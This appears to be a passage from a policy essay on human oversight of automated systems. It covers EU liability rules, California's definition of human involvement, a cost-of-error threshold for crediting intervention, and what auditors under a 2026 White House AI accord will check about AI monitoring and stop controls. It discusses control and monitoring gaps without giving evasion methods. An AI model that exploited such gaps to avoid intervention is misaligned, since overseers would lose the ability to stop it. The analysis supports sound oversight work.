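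The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame onto an overseer. If a defective factory robot injures a visitor, the manufacturer cannot reduce her compensation by showing that the factory's overseer failed to press stop, although it may be able to recover a share from the factory. If the overseer herself is injured, her own fault can reduce her compensation. The manufacturer then has a strong motive to argue that she could have intervened, so she has a strong reason to ask for its logs and tests.

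The directive has two gaps. First, courts can order companies to disclose only evidence they have, so a manufacturer that never recorded whether the stop control was working may have nothing to hand over. Second, the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so the agency's claimants could not use it to recover a missed payment.

California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy regulator completed in 2025, approach the problem through a definition. A business counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer does three things:

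- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare without such involvement has to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses using such systems before 2027 have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The definition is not met if a reviewer could have looked at a file but did not. It sets no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a medical claim cannot have analysed it. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a government benefits agency.

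### The cost of each mistake

An assessor can credit a capability that does not exist or reject one that does. Let *a* be the cost of the first mistake and *b* the cost of the second. To keep the expected cost low, the assessor should credit the capability only if the probability that it exists is greater than:

a ÷ (a + b)

If wrongly crediting the capability is as bad as wrongly denying it, the threshold is 50 per cent, the balance of probabilities. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91 per cent, and at twenty times it is 95 per cent.

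Before a system goes live, wrongly accepting that a human could intervene is usually a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it. If a regulator accepts a stop control that does not work, thousands of claimants may go unpaid, and the agency has no reason to build another safeguard. If the regulator rejects one that does work, the agency has to run more drills or add an automatic limit. There is good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency, since it can make a wrongful rejection less likely by keeping better records, and the claimants cannot produce that evidence.

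Wrongly finding that the duty manager could have intervened also does more harm when the agency is blaming her. She loses her job for something she could not have prevented, and the agency thinks replacing her has fixed the problem, so the next manager faces the same late alert.

Wrongly finding that a human could not have intervened can do more harm when the automated system does a lot of good. Suppose a hospital's software detects strokes earlier than doctors can, and doctors reliably catch its occasional false alarms. If a regulator wrongly decides that the doctors' oversight is inadequate and orders the hospital to switch the software off, more strokes may go untreated. Such a mistake also does more harm in a criminal inquiry into a commander who really could have stopped a massacre, though criminal courts still demand very strong proof because the opposite mistake would imprison someone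 who could not have stopped it.

During an emergency, trying a control requires much less evidence that it works than relying on it does. If the agency's stop button has only a one in ten chance of working and pressing it does no harm, the manager should press it. Some interventions do harm, as happened at Three Mile Island, so this advice holds only for controls that fail safely.

The formula needs accurate figures for *a* and *b*, and an operator will tend to underestimate the harm to other people. The assessor, not the operator, should therefore set the threshold, and do so before seeing the evidence.

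### What the White House auditors will check

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

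That is a question about operation, so a paper review alone should not be enough to answer it. But the companies decide what they intend. The accord covers monitoring models for dangerous capabilities and preventing them from hacking into other systems, but it does not mention a stop control or staff who can use one. An auditor could therefore find that detection worked as intended without asking whether anyone could act on an alert. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's monitors flagged a training run that then continued for hours.

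The agreement leaves much else open. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish results, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, for instance if one hires a firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real.

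On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and the companies may hire auditors a month before they settle the standards. The phrase "monitor model safety", which also appears in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not describe an audit of controls. Monitoring models means looking for dangerous behaviour, while auditing controls means checking whether the company would notice that behaviour and respond.

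The companies could include human intervention in the scope of their auditors' contracts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists escalation and override controls among those on which a company's own auditors could give assurance. An external auditor could test the same controls over at least six months, using unannounced drills that run from an alert until the model's last output stops, and give reasonable assurance on the result.
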